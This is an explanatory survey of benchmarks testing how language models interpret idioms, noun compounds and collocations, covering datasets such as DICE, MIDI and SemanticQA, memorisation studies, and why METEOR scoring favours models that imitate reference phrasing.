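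*KoAGE* (2026) offers another way to separate recall from generalisation, by testing new Korean words from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date after which it has seen no text. Commercial models could define 34.7% of the earlier words and 11.1% of the later ones. One example sentence raised the scores by about 20 points, but the models still could not define two thirds of the later words. These words are harder than "chocolate crocodile" in one respect, because each has an accepted meaning that its parts may not reveal, whereas any sensible reading of an invented compound is acceptable.

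## Phrases that are literal in one sentence and idiomatic in another

Unlike an invented compound, for which a model has no stored meaning, a potentially idiomatic expression such as "made a face" or "hit the road" has two established meanings. The model has to determine which one is intended. *Contextualized Embeddings Encode Monolingual and Cross-lingual Knowledge of Idiomaticity* (Fakharian and Cook, 2021) gives the examples of marchers who had hit the road before five in the morning (idiomatic) and a falling block of rock that hit the road close to a guide (literal).

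In the standard test, a model reads a sentence containing one of these phrases and labels the phrase idiomatic or literal. If the label can be guessed without the context, for example from the phrase's most common use or its grammatical form, a high score is not evidence that the model used the context.

### Collections of labelled sentences

These are some of the most used collections, with sizes from Torunoğlu-Selamet, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding*:

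| Collection | Languages | Phrases | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNC-Tokens (2008) | English | 53 | 2,566 |
| MAGPIE (2020) | English | 2,007 | 56,622 |
| AStitchInLanguageModels (2021) | English, Portuguese | 336 | 6,430 |
| SemEval-2022 Task 2 | English, Portuguese, Galician | 50 | 8,683 |

VNC-Tokens contains only verbs with a noun as their object, like "hit the road", while MAGPIE covers idioms of many grammatical types. *AStitchInLanguageModels* (2021) uses naturally occurring sentences with noun compounds and has two tasks, detecting idiomatic uses and representing their meaning in a vector. The 2022 SemEval competition grew out of it and kept both tasks. Programs decided whether a sentence contained an idiomatic expression in the first task, and in the second they scored how similar two sentences were in meaning, whether or not either contained an idiom.

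The competition set has about 170 sentences per phrase, so a score depends heavily on whether the test phrases also appeared in training.

### Seen and unseen idioms

Fakharian and Cook measured this dependence on 613 sentences from VNC-Tokens, which contain 14 different phrases. They fine-tuned several models to label the sentences. For seen idioms, they trained on about three quarters of the sentences for each phrase and tested on the rest. For unseen idioms, they held back every sentence with one phrase, trained on the other 13 phrases, and repeated this until they had tested all 14. The scores are accuracies in percent:

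| Method | Seen idioms | Unseen idioms |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 62.9 | 63.3 |
| Rule based on grammatical form | 71.1 | 70.0 |
| Multilingual BERT | 83.8 | 74.3 |
| BERT | 89.3 | 78.6 |
| RoBERTa | 88.6 | 82.3 |

Every model did worse on unseen idioms. One likely reason is that the models memorised labels for the seen phrases, since each had the same share of idiomatic uses in training and in the test. A lexical split guards against this memorising. The first row doesn't measure the shortcut, because it uses one label for all 14 phrases.

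The rule in the second row needs no labelled examples. Because idioms tend to keep a fixed form, it labels "hit the road" as idiomatic but "hit a road" and "the road was hit" as literal. Multilingual BERT beat it by only about 4 points on unseen idioms. BERT and RoBERTa did better, but some of their success may also come from grammatical form. When Fakharian and Cook gave them the rule's answer as an extra input, the models' scores changed by less than 2 points, suggesting they had already picked up most of that information.

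Some of what models learn does carry over to new phrases. Multilingual BERT, trained on the English sentences, labelled 72.4% of the Russian ones correctly, compared with 54.3% for always choosing the most common label. In a study of Slovene that Miletić and Schulte im Walde review, multilingual BERT's F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.90 on unseen idioms, while that of a model pretrained on only three languages fell from 0.95 to 0.84.

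But an idiom in another language isn't always new to the model. *MultiCoPIE for cross lingual PIE disambiguation* (2025) describes a classifier trained on English and tested on Catalan, Italian and Russian. The Italian *rompere il ghiaccio* and the Catalan *trencar el gel* both mean "break the ice", word for word and as idioms. *G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier did substantially better on idioms with such a counterpart in English.

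### Completing an idiom from memory

Even in a single language, "unseen" only means that the phrase was missing from the labelled training sentences. BERT's pretraining text probably contained "hit the road" many times. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a way to find out which idioms a model has memorised, by removing the last word and checking whether the model can supply it. Many things can be spilt, so a model that completes "crying over spilt" with "milk" is probably recalling the idiom.

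This reasoning works only if the ending is hard to guess. Haviv and colleagues therefore dropped idioms whose last word other models could predict from part of the phrase, and those whose last word was close in meaning to an earlier one. They also dropped idioms of fewer than four words, since "break a" could continue with "window" or "promise" as well as "leg". These filters removed more than half of the collected idioms and left 814.

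| Model | Idioms completed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 364 | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 392 | 48.2% |
| BERT base | 230 | 28.3% |
| BERT large | 305 | 37.5% |

These shares are probably too low, because a model may have stored an idiom and still rank another word first.

Haviv and colleagues studied recall by converting the vector after each layer into a ranking of possible next words, which the model normally does only after its last layer. The models recalled memorised idioms in two stages. In GPT-2 large, the right word was near the top of the ranking by layer 20 of 36, but its probability was still below 0.1. The later layers then raised the probability sharply. The final probability was above 0.6 for memorised idioms in all four models, compared with about 0.2 for the models' predictions on other idioms and on short Wikipedia extracts.

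They checked this account by switching off parts of GPT-2 medium while it completed 100 memorised idioms. Interference in the first layer could change every prediction. The effect shrank quickly over the first ten layers, and interference in the upper layers rarely changed the predicted word. Most of the retrieval therefore seems to happen in the early layers. Miletić and Schulte im Walde conclude that, for tests that use vectors, the best layer for representing a phrase may depend on whether the model has memorised it.

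*Memorization or Reasoning?* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could supply the last word of an idiom and whether they could identify its meaning, using a collection of 64,660 idioms in six languages. To test meaning, it asked the model to choose from five options and gave credit only if the model chose correctly with the options in three different orders. GPT-4o succeeded on 96.4% of the English idioms it could complete and 90.4% of those it couldn't. In Korean the figures were 83.3% and 72.9%. Memorised wording helps, but GPT-4o could usually identify an idiom's meaning even when it couldn't complete the idiom.

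Kim and colleagues conclude that models combine memory with reasoning from the idiom's words. They also found that GPT-4o had memorised fewer English idioms (67%) than Aya-Expanse (80%), a much smaller model. The comparison isn't fair because Aya-Expanse passed if the right word was among its five most probable, while GPT-4o had to produce it in at least one of five nearly identical attempts.

### DICE: the same words in both senses

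A model that has memorized an idiom can misread the phrase when it is used literally. Some earlier test sets rarely exposed this error because the phrase takes a different form in their literal examples. *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) reports that most literal uses in MAGPIE change the form of the expression. In one pair that Miletić and Schulte im Walde sampled from MAGPIE, a victory was "on the cards" in the idiomatic sentence and something was written "on the card" in the literal one, so a model can tell them apart by the plural.

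DICE, the test set that Mi and colleagues built, keeps the form constant. They made it as follows:

1. They selected 680 idiomatic phrases and 103 idiomatic noun compounds that each appear in two existing datasets.
2. They asked GPT-4 for three sentences per expression that use it literally without changing its form.
3. Four annotators with a background in linguistics rejected every sentence in which the idiomatic meaning still came through. They agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.95) and kept 1,033 of the 2,349 sentences.
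4. For each expression, Mi and colleagues added an equal number of idiomatic sentences from MAGPIE and AStitchInLanguageModels.

The resulting dataset has 2,066 sentences for 402 expressions. For example, one sentence uses "against the grain" literally, with carpenters advising against sanding wood that way, while its counterpart uses the phrase idiomatically, with a woman giving in out of duty although it goes against the grain.

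Because the two senses are equally common for each expression, a program that ignores the sentence and gives each expression a fixed label scores exactly 50%. Mi and colleagues also counted the expressions for which a model labelled every idiomatic sentence correctly, every literal sentence correctly, or both. They call the last figure strict consistency. They tested 13 models with three wordings of the prompt and no solved examples. Here are the average results for seven of them, in percent:

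| Model | Accuracy | All idiomatic uses right | All literal uses right | Strict consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 88.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 87.0 | 81.8 | 72.6 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 48.6 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL (11B) | 76.4 | 63.9 | 58.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.5 | 82.6 | 44.4 | 32.8 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 69.6 | 93.2 | 24.5 | 21.8 |
| FLAN-T5 Small (80M) | 50.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

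The other models were two smaller versions of Llama 2, a smaller Llama 3, two more sizes of FLAN-T5, and GPT-4. Mi and colleagues set GPT-4's results aside because it had written the literal sentences, though its 88.5% accuracy was no better than Llama 3.1's. The article also lists separate accuracies for idiomatic and literal sentences, but these appear to be F1 scores, because FLAN-T5 Small got every literal sentence right and its literal accuracy is listed as 66.7%.

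Much of the fall from accuracy to strict consistency, which Mi and colleagues read as a sign that models rely on shallow cues, would occur even if mistakes were random. An expression has about five sentences on average, so a model that is right 88.5% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would get all five right for about 54% of expressions (0.885 to the fifth power). Llama 3.1's strict consistency was 60.4%. A model with 88.5% accuracy that ignored context for some expressions but was perfect on the rest would have a strict consistency of 77%, because its mistakes would be concentrated in a few expressions.

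Comparing results for the two senses gives stronger evidence of whether models use context. Llama 2 labelled every idiomatic use correctly for 93% of expressions, but every literal use correctly for only 25%, so it mostly labelled expressions as idiomatic regardless of the sentence. GPT-3.5 had the same tendency. The three best models had no such strong preference, so they must have used the context much of the time.

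Strict consistency also varied with the wording of the prompt. Its standard deviation across the three prompts was 12 points for Llama 3 and nearly 10 for GPT-4o, so their order in the table is uncertain. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised GPT-4o's strict consistency to 63.5%, the highest in the study, but reduced FLAN-T5 XXL's to 1.5%.

Mi and colleagues also tested whether accuracy depends on how common an idiom is, using counts from a web corpus of 52 billion words. For 9 of the 13 models, frequency had no consistent relation to overall accuracy. With more common expressions, the models tended to be better at recognising literal uses and worse at recognising idiomatic ones. Mi and colleagues suggest that models have been exposed to common expressions in both senses and default to the literal reading, but say that this needs further study. The Llama models were also more accurate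 on sentences to which they assigned a higher probability, while for the FLAN-T5 models the relation was negative or negligible.

The literal sentences in DICE average 15 words and the idiomatic ones 28, because GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences and the idiomatic ones come from ordinary text. A model trained on DICE could learn to tell them apart by length or style, though this matters less for models given no examples. The annotators also had to discard expressions such as "set eyes on" because no sentence could suppress their usual meaning, so DICE includes only idioms that allow both readings. It also covers only English.

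### Eighteen languages and newer models

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi et al., 2026) extends the comparison of literal and idiomatic uses to 18 languages and dialects and to newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its dataset, MIDI, has 2,278 idioms. Native speakers wrote a sentence using each idiom in its idiomatic meaning and, where possible, another using its literal meaning. GPT-5 drafted a short dialogue for each meaning, and the native speakers revised it. They had to rewrite nearly all of the drafts in Yoruba, Minangkabau and Emirati Arabic.

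For each text, the model chose what the phrase meant from four options: the idiomatic meaning, the literal meaning and a wrong version of each. Almheiri and colleagues grouped the languages by how much digital text and support they have. The scores are accuracies in percent:

| Languages | GPT-5.2, idiomatic uses | GPT-5.2, literal uses | Gemini 2.5 Pro, idiomatic uses | Gemini 2.5 Pro, literal uses |
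|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (Chinese, Japanese, Russian) | 97.0 | 35.2 | 98.6 | 40.2 |
| Medium-resource (Indonesian, Vietnamese, Emirati Arabic) | 97.2 | 76.8 | 99.2 | 72.1 |
| Low-resource (12 languages and dialects) | 86.7 | 58.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 |

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.5%, GPT-5.2 74.4% and the best open model, Gemma-3, 71.0%. Random guessing would score 25%, but a program that always chose the idiomatic meaning would score about 54%, since 4,556 of the 8,378 texts use the phrase idiomatically. The overall scores also make the medium-resource languages look easier than they are, because Vietnamese has no literal items and Indonesian has them for only 57% of its idioms.

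Asked for an idiom's figurative meaning without any context, the two strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, chose correctly 95.0% and 89.3% of the time. Given only the phrase and its two meanings to choose from, Gemini preferred the idiomatic one by 79 percentage points. Mixtral, an older open model, had almost no preference and scored highest on literal uses, at 64%. Almheiri and colleagues conclude that a strong preference for idiomatic readings helps with idiomatic uses but hurts with literal ones.

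The question's wording may encourage this, because it doesn't specify the phrase's meaning in the text, and someone could reasonably answer with the dictionary meaning. The options were also written to fit the dialogues, so the literal option doesn't always match the literal sentence, especially in Japanese. But native speakers answered the same questions and averaged 94% on a sample from nine languages, so neither flaw explains most of the models' errors. On the same sample, the best proprietary model for each language averaged 81% and the best open model 72%.

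| Language | People | Best proprietary model | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Russian | 99 | 65 | 86 |
| Yoruba | 96 | 89 | 23 |
| Indonesian | 91 | 88 | 88 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 89 | 62 | 65 |
| Japanese | 88 | 71 | 69 |

The sample includes about ten idioms for most languages, so small gaps in scores mean little. The large gaps have different causes. In Russian, where an open model beat the proprietary ones, the problem seems to be the preference for idiomatic readings. In Yoruba, the best open model scored no better than chance, probably because the open models lacked knowledge of the language.

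### Idioms across languages and in pictures

Other 2026 benchmarks measure knowledge of idioms without testing whether a model can tell the two senses apart. Ye, Sun and colleagues tested whether models can match idioms with similar meanings across nine languages. For example, the Chinese idiom for keeping one's mouth shut literally compares the mouth to a bottle, and its French equivalent is *tenir sa langue*, "hold one's tongue". Models chose from four options, including a literal translation of the original idiom. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 65.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best scores were 69.2% when the answer was in Chinese, 65.4% when it was in English and 62.9% for other languages. Literal translations were a dominant source of errors.

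People would probably not score 100% on this test either, because Ye, Sun and colleagues paired the idioms automatically by comparing their English definitions. Three language models judged samples from every language combination except Chinese–English, and rated 68.5% of the pairs fully equivalent and 92.3% at least partly equivalent.

*To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?* (Akter, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on Bangla, which has hundreds of millions of speakers but few language resources. The best model chose the right meaning for 76% of idioms. The wrong options were randomly chosen meanings of other idioms, so the test was easier than one that includes a literal reading among the options. The models also paraphrased sentences containing idioms. Phi-4-mini had the highest average on the automatic measures, but human raters preferred the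 paraphrases of Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Automatic scores for noun compound paraphrases also disagreed with human judgments.

Torunoğlu-Selamet and colleagues built the XMPIE dataset to compare the same idiom across languages. Its 89 language experts started from a list of English expressions and looked for equivalents in 34 languages and language variants. A "bad apple" is a "lousy sheep" in Ukrainian, and a "chocolate teapot", meaning something useless, is a "basin without bottom" in Brazil and a plaster on a wooden leg in Portugal. The dataset has 3,054 expressions, and for some of them the experts also generated five pictures each. One picture shows the idiomatic meaning, one the literal meaning, two show something related to either meaning, and one is unrelated.

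Torunoğlu-Selamet and colleagues have so far tested only EVA-CLIP-18B, a model that matches images with text, and in only five languages. The model received each expression without a sentence and ranked the five pictures. In English, it put the literal picture first for 90% of expressions and the idiomatic one for 6%. In Ecuadorian Spanish, it put the literal picture first for 23.4% and the idiomatic one for 37.5%. In Turkish, the figures were 23.2% for the literal picture and 14.3% for the idiomatic one, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

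The scores for the whole ranking look much better, at 0.88 to 0.95 out of 1, but a random order would average about 0.84 because the measure gives full credit for either meaning and half credit for the related pictures. The lack of a sentence for context is a bigger limitation, because without one neither the literal nor the idiomatic picture is the right answer. XMPIE's design would allow researchers to add sentences and check whether a model that understands an idiom in one language also understands its equivalent in another.

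## Extraction, classification and interpretation tested side by side

Most of the benchmarks so far use one type of phrase and one way of answering. When a model does well on idioms in one benchmark and badly on noun compounds in another, the cause could be the phrases, the question or the scoring. SemanticQA, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, combines several phrase types and three kinds of task with a shared prompt format. Its predecessor was LexBench, a 2024 suite of ten similar tasks. Liu and colleagues tested 15 models on it and concluded that models had matched or outperformed people on most of the tasks.

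### Three tasks for one idiom

Liu and colleagues illustrate the tasks with a sentence saying that it was not rocket science to work out why someone had quoted Goebbels:

- In extraction, the model receives the sentence and has to copy out the idiom, "rocket science".
- In classification, it also receives the idiom and chooses its meaning from four options, which are "projectile knowledge", "difficult problem", "proper noun" and "meta usage".
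- In interpretation, it explains the idiom in its own words. The reference answer is "something complex and difficult".

"Proper noun" is sometimes the right choice, as in a text that describes a covered pavilion next to Silver Lining Tire Recycling.

The suite applies these tasks to idioms, noun compounds and collocations, which are conventional pairings such as "heavy rain". For phrases built around verbs it has only extraction. The table shows the number of test items:

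| Phrase type | Extraction | Classification | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | 447 | 273 (choose the meaning) | 818 |
| Collocations | 305 | 305 (name the relation between the words) | 305 |
| Noun compounds | 720 | 242 (judge compositionality) | 110 |
| Verbal expressions | 475 | – | – |

Nearly all the items come from existing English datasets. The compositionality labels are based on sentence-level ratings by Garcia and colleagues. The compound paraphrases come from Coil and Shwartz's cleaned collection, and ChatGPT wrote the sentences that accompany them. Each task has its own source, so the three idiom tasks use different sentences, and a gap between their scores can come from differences in the data.

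Classification scores are accuracies. An extraction counts as correct only if it exactly matches the answer key, so "the alarm clock rings" scores zero if the key has "alarm clock rings". The main score for interpretation is METEOR, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference.

### Where people lead and where models lead

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. Thirteen answered prompts, and the other four were versions of BERT and T5 fine-tuned on training data for each task. The human scores come from three graduate students of linguistics, who each answered 100 randomly chosen items per task after a short training phase. All scores are out of 100:

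| Task | People | GPT-5, no examples | GPT-5, five examples | Best model in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms: choose the meaning | 71.0 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 85.4 (GPT-5) |
| Collocations: name the relation | 47.0 | 75.4 | 84.3 | 86.2 (GPT-5) |
| Compounds: judge compositionality | 71.0 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 70.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Idioms: extract | 87.0 | 67.6 | 78.7 | 78.7 (GPT-5) |
| Collocations: extract | 50.0 | 36.7 | 68.9 | 77.8 (GPT-4) |
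| Compounds: extract | 73.0 | 64.3 | 79.0 | 85.4 (GPT-4) |
| Verb-particle constructions: extract | 85.0 | 74.2 | 74.7 | 82.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Light verb constructions: extract | 55.0 | 28.9 | 38.3 | 52.2 (fine-tuned BERT) |
| Verbal idioms: extract | 78.0 | 56.2 | 50.5 | 59.1 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Idioms: interpret (METEOR) | 20.5 | 13.9 | 22.5 | 26.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Collocations: interpret (METEOR) | 16.7 | 33.7 | 37.4 | 41.6 (OpenAI o3) |
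| Compounds: interpret (METEOR) | 17.2 | 57.3 | 75.3 | 83.8 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

With 100 items, the human accuracies have margins of error of 7 to 10 points, so the best model and people are level on compositionality (70.1 and 71.0). The model's score is also the highest of many attempts, and no model scored above 66.8 on this task without solved examples. The gap on verbal idioms (59.1 and 78.0) is too large to be chance, even though the test set apparently had only 105 of them, judging by the scores.

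The other tasks on which people led also involved finding phrases, namely idioms and the two other types of verbal expression. Light verb constructions were hard for both people and models. People found 55% of them, a BERT model trained on sentences from the same collection found 52.2%, and the best prompted model found 43.3%. Like the probes of Shwartz and Dagan, BERT could learn the annotators' conventions from its training sentences, while the prompted models saw at most five examples.

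Surprisingly, GPT-4, released in 2023, beat GPT-5 at extracting collocations and compounds. GPT-4's scores are identical to those in LexBench, so Liu and colleagues seem to have carried them over. The human accuracies are also the same in both suites. Changes in the prompts or the answer parser may account for some of the difference between the models, since Liu and colleagues wrote separate parsing rules for each model's output.

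The *Empirical findings* page on SemanticQA's website doesn't match the published article. For instance, it lists o3 at 81.5% on choosing the meaning of idioms when given no examples, while the article has 57.1%, and it includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the article did not test. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among the newest models in the article, have since had successors, so a low score in the table may no longer apply to the leading models.

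### What solved examples add

Liu and colleagues ran most of the prompted models with no solved examples, three and five. The effect ranged from a large gain to a large loss:

| Task | Model | No examples | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds: interpret (METEOR) | DeepSeek-R1 | 31.4 | 68.3 | 68.7 |
| Collocations: extract | GPT-5 | 36.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| Idioms: choose the meaning | OpenAI o3 | 57.1 | 79.5 | 83.5 |
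| Compounds: judge compositionality | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.0 | 61.4 | 70.1 |
| Compounds: judge compositionality | OpenAI o3 | 65.2 | 58.9 | 63.5 |
| Verbal idioms: extract | GPT-5 | 56.2 | 51.4 | 50.5 |
| Idioms: extract | Claude Instant 1 | 72.2 | 60.8 | 47.4 |

The largest gains from examples are on tasks where the instructions leave the form of the answer open. GPT-5 nearly doubled its score on extracting collocations when given three examples. It can hardly have learned much about English collocations from so few, so the examples probably showed it how many words to copy. In the first example sentence, the expected answer is "alarm clock rings", but "clock rings" or "alarm clock" would also have been reasonable.

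Liu and colleagues found that extraction scores may fall when the test sentences look different from the examples. Claude Instant 1, an old model, lost 25 points on idioms this way.

A definition can provide some of the same help as solved examples. In a separate experiment on verbal expressions, Liu and colleagues named the type of phrase to look for and defined it, for example by explaining that the meaning of a verb-particle construction is at least partly non-compositional. Without solved examples, this raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 51.6% to 64.1% and GPT-5's from 52.0% to 59.6%. With five examples, the definition added only 1.2 points for DeepSeek-R1, as one would expect if the examples and the definition gave it the same information, but it added 6.9 points for GPT-5.

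### How METEOR gives people 17 and a model 84

The strangest result in the main table is on compound interpretation, where linguistics students scored 17.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83.8. Calculating a few METEOR scores by hand helps explain the gap.

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, designed the measure for machine translation, where a program's translation can be compared with one by a person. The original version works as follows:

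1. It pairs up the words of the answer and the reference. Two words match if they are identical, have the same stem ("computer" and "computers") or are synonyms in WordNet.
2. It calculates precision P, the share of the answer's words that have a match, and recall R, the share of the reference's words that have one.
3. It combines them into an average that depends mostly on recall: F = 10PR / (R + 9P).
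4. It groups the matched words into chunks, which are stretches that appear in the same order and without a break in both texts. The penalty for broken-up matches is 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³.
5. The score is F × (1 − penalty). If there are several references, only the best score counts.

One of the compounds in SemanticQA is "ruler line", and a reference paraphrase is "line drawn with a ruler". Here are three invented answers:

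| Answer | Matches | P | R | Chunks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| line drawn using a ruler | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.75 |
| line drawn without a ruler | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.75 |
| a straight mark along a measuring edge | 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |

For the first answer, F is 0.8, the penalty is 0.5 × (2/4)³ = 0.0625, and the score is 0.8 × 0.9375 = 0.75. The second answer gets the same score, although it means the opposite. The third is a fair description, but its only match is the word "a".

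Liu and colleagues cite a later version, *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014), which adds matches between longer phrases from a paraphrase table. In the English version, content words count three times as much as function words such as "a". The penalty also changed, so the scores differ, but the third answer would still get almost nothing.

Nearly all the compound references have the same form, with the head first and the modifier last. A model that writes "line", a verb and "ruler" therefore comes close to a match, while a student who describes the object well without mentioning the ruler gets a low score. Each compound also has about 44 references, and if the scoring program used them all, an answer only had to resemble the closest one. Collocations have five references each, and the best score on them was 41.6.

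The effect of solved examples fits this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 more than doubled its METEOR score after seeing three paraphrases in the right form. LexBench has similar results for ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. People scored 39.0 on compounds, while GPT-4 scored 28.7 without examples and 68.5 with three. Three examples can't have taught GPT-4 the meanings of more than a hundred other compounds.

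Training gave T5 the same advantage over GPT-3 in Coil and Shwartz's tests. In SemanticQA, the prompted models learned the form from the examples, but the people apparently didn't follow it.

Form may not explain everything, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2 without any examples, so it either tends to write in this form already or has seen some of the references, many of which come from the 2013 competition and have been public for years.

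The human METEOR score of 17.2 is suspicious. Liu and colleagues report both METEOR and ROUGE-L on compounds for four models with zero, three and five examples, and the two scores are never more than 7 points apart. For people they are 22 points apart, if the ROUGE-L score of 39.0 from LexBench belongs to the same answers. The models' pattern suggests a human METEOR score of roughly 33. The reported score may have come from a different calculation or from fewer references. Even a score of 33 would leave people 50 points behind Claude, so the conclusion about form would stand, but 17.2 is not a reliable measure of how well people understand compounds.

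The third measure, BERTScore, compares BERT vectors and should give credit for synonyms. People also scored lowest on this measure for compounds, at 80.3, compared with 97.6 for Claude with five examples. The measure is hardly informative for idioms, since the 13 prompted models scored between 85.1 and 88.7 and people scored 87.6. High cosines between unrelated vectors probably compress the scale here too.

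METEOR is unreliable for scoring single answers. In Banerjee and Lavie's comparison of seven Chinese-to-English translation programs, METEOR scores had a correlation of 0.964 with human judgements when averaged for each program, but only 0.331 for individual sentences. Averaging removes a lot of noise, but not a bias that affects all of one person's or model's answers, such as a different way of phrasing explanations. Translations can also vary less than explanations, because they have to render the same sentence. Liu and colleagues advise against making strong claims from comparisons between people and models, and they see high interpretation scores more as evidence that models can imitate the examples than that they have the meaning right.

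### Labelling collocations with more and more relations

On naming the relation in a collocation, the students scored 47.0 and GPT-5 86.2, and here the scoring is plain accuracy. The labels come from a linguistic theory of "lexical functions", which describe what one word of a collocation adds to the other:

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Intense | heavy rain |
| Weak | slight accent |
| Genuine | clear message |
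| Not genuine | groundless accusation |
| Positive | fresh bread |
| Negative | undue advantage |
| Typical sound | an alarm clock rings |
| Perform | give advice |

Several of these categories are hard to tell apart. A clear message is surely also positive, and a groundless accusation negative. GPT-5 with five examples labelled 257 of the 305 collocations correctly. Of its 48 errors, 39 confused intense, genuine and positive with one another, or weak, not genuine and negative with one another, including nine "not genuine" collocations that it labelled negative. The students, after a short training phase, probably made the same mistakes more often. Their 47% reflects how well they had learned the technical labels, which is different from understanding "heavy rain".

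Liu and colleagues also varied the number of relations from 1 to 16, with 30 collocations for each. For sets of two, four and eight, they averaged the results over three random selections of relations. The table gives accuracies in percent. The column of predicted scores is not theirs:

| Relations | Random guessing | DeepSeek-R1, no examples | Predicted for DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5, three examples | Fine-tuned BERT (large) |
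|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 81.7 | – | 92.8 | 98.9 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 68.9 | 64 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 49.3 | 48 | 74.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 6.3 | 35.4 | 35 | 65.8 | 71.8 |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 81.7% with two labels to 35.4% with sixteen, but it seems to have been about as good at telling a right label from a wrong one throughout. It had more wrong labels to choose from, which makes any test harder. The predictions of how much accuracy should fall assume that a model gives every label a score with some random noise, that the right label scores higher on average by a fixed amount, and that the highest score wins, which is a standard way to model choices in psychology. If the fixed amount is set to give 81.7% accuracy with two labels, accuracy should be about 64% with four, 48% with eight and 35% with sixteen. DeepSeek-R1's actual scores are as high as these or slightly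 higher.

BERT, trained on labelled collocations, beat every prompted model at each size above one. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning from a prompt does not fully replace such training when the distinctions are fine. Scores also depend on which relations are tested. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.6% on the eight relations in the main table but averaged 49.3% on random sets of eight.

### When one task feeds the next

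In practice, a program that explains idioms in a text has to find them first. Liu and colleagues therefore chained the tasks, so that a model extracted a phrase and then interpreted or classified it. A wrong extraction counts as zero for the whole chain. These are GPT-5's results without solved examples. Interpretation scores are METEOR and the rest are accuracies. For the four classification chains, the share of correct extractions is calculated from the other two columns:

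| Chain | Correct extractions | Next step, after a correct extraction | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom, then interpretation | 48.3 | 17.4 | 8.4 |
| Collocation, then interpretation | 26.2 | 37.6 | 9.9 |
| Idiom, then choice of meaning | 83 | 79.3 | 65.9 |
| Compound, then compositionality | 53 | 68.8 | 36.5 |
| Collocation, then one of 8 relations | 51 | 76.2 | 38.8 |
| Collocation, then one of 16 relations | 52 | 63.4 | 33.1 |

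The score for a whole chain is the product of the other two columns, so most of the drop comes from multiplying them. Once GPT-5 had found the right collocation, it chose the correct relation from eight options 76.2% of the time, about the same as the 75.4% it scored when the prompt supplied the collocation. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from extraction, which Liu and colleagues also identify as the main bottleneck.

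Three solved examples raised GPT-5's score for the chain with 16 relations from 33.1% to 43.4%, but its score for compounds only from 36.5% to 37.3%.

GPT-5 found 83% of the idioms in one chain, 48.3% in another, and 67.6% when extraction was the only task. The chains must use different sentences from the extraction-only task, whose collection has no reference interpretations, and this may explain some of the variation. GPT-5 may also extract less carefully when it has to interpret the phrase in the same answer, but the data can't separate the two explanations.

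Liu and colleagues give no human scores for the chains. Multiplying the students' scores on the separate tasks gives rough estimates of 62% for idioms followed by a choice of meaning (0.87 × 0.71) and 52% for compounds followed by compositionality (0.73 × 0.71). GPT-5's best scores on these chains were 66.3% and 38.6%. By these estimates, people would probably also score much lower on a chain than on the separate tasks, and GPT-5 is behind them on compounds but not on idioms.

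## What a low or high score says about linguistic competence

Linguists distinguish what a speaker knows about a language from how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. In 1965 Noam Chomsky called these competence and performance. Performance also depends on memory, attention and other factors largely unrelated to language. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" probably knows the past tense of "swim" and made a slip, whereas one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks knowledge of Mandarin. Benchmarks measure performance, but researchers often use the scores to decide whether a model understands noun compounds or idioms, which is a question about competence.

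*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) recommends comparing machines with people the way psychologists compare infants or animals with adults. Babies drop their favourite toys, seemingly unconcerned about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that appears to float than at one resting on a surface. Apparently they expect unsupported objects to fall, and drop their toys because they have poor motor control. Sometimes a fairer test confirms the difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

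Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison between people and machines fairer: putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. The second can be applied to image classifiers, some of which label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. These classifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance.

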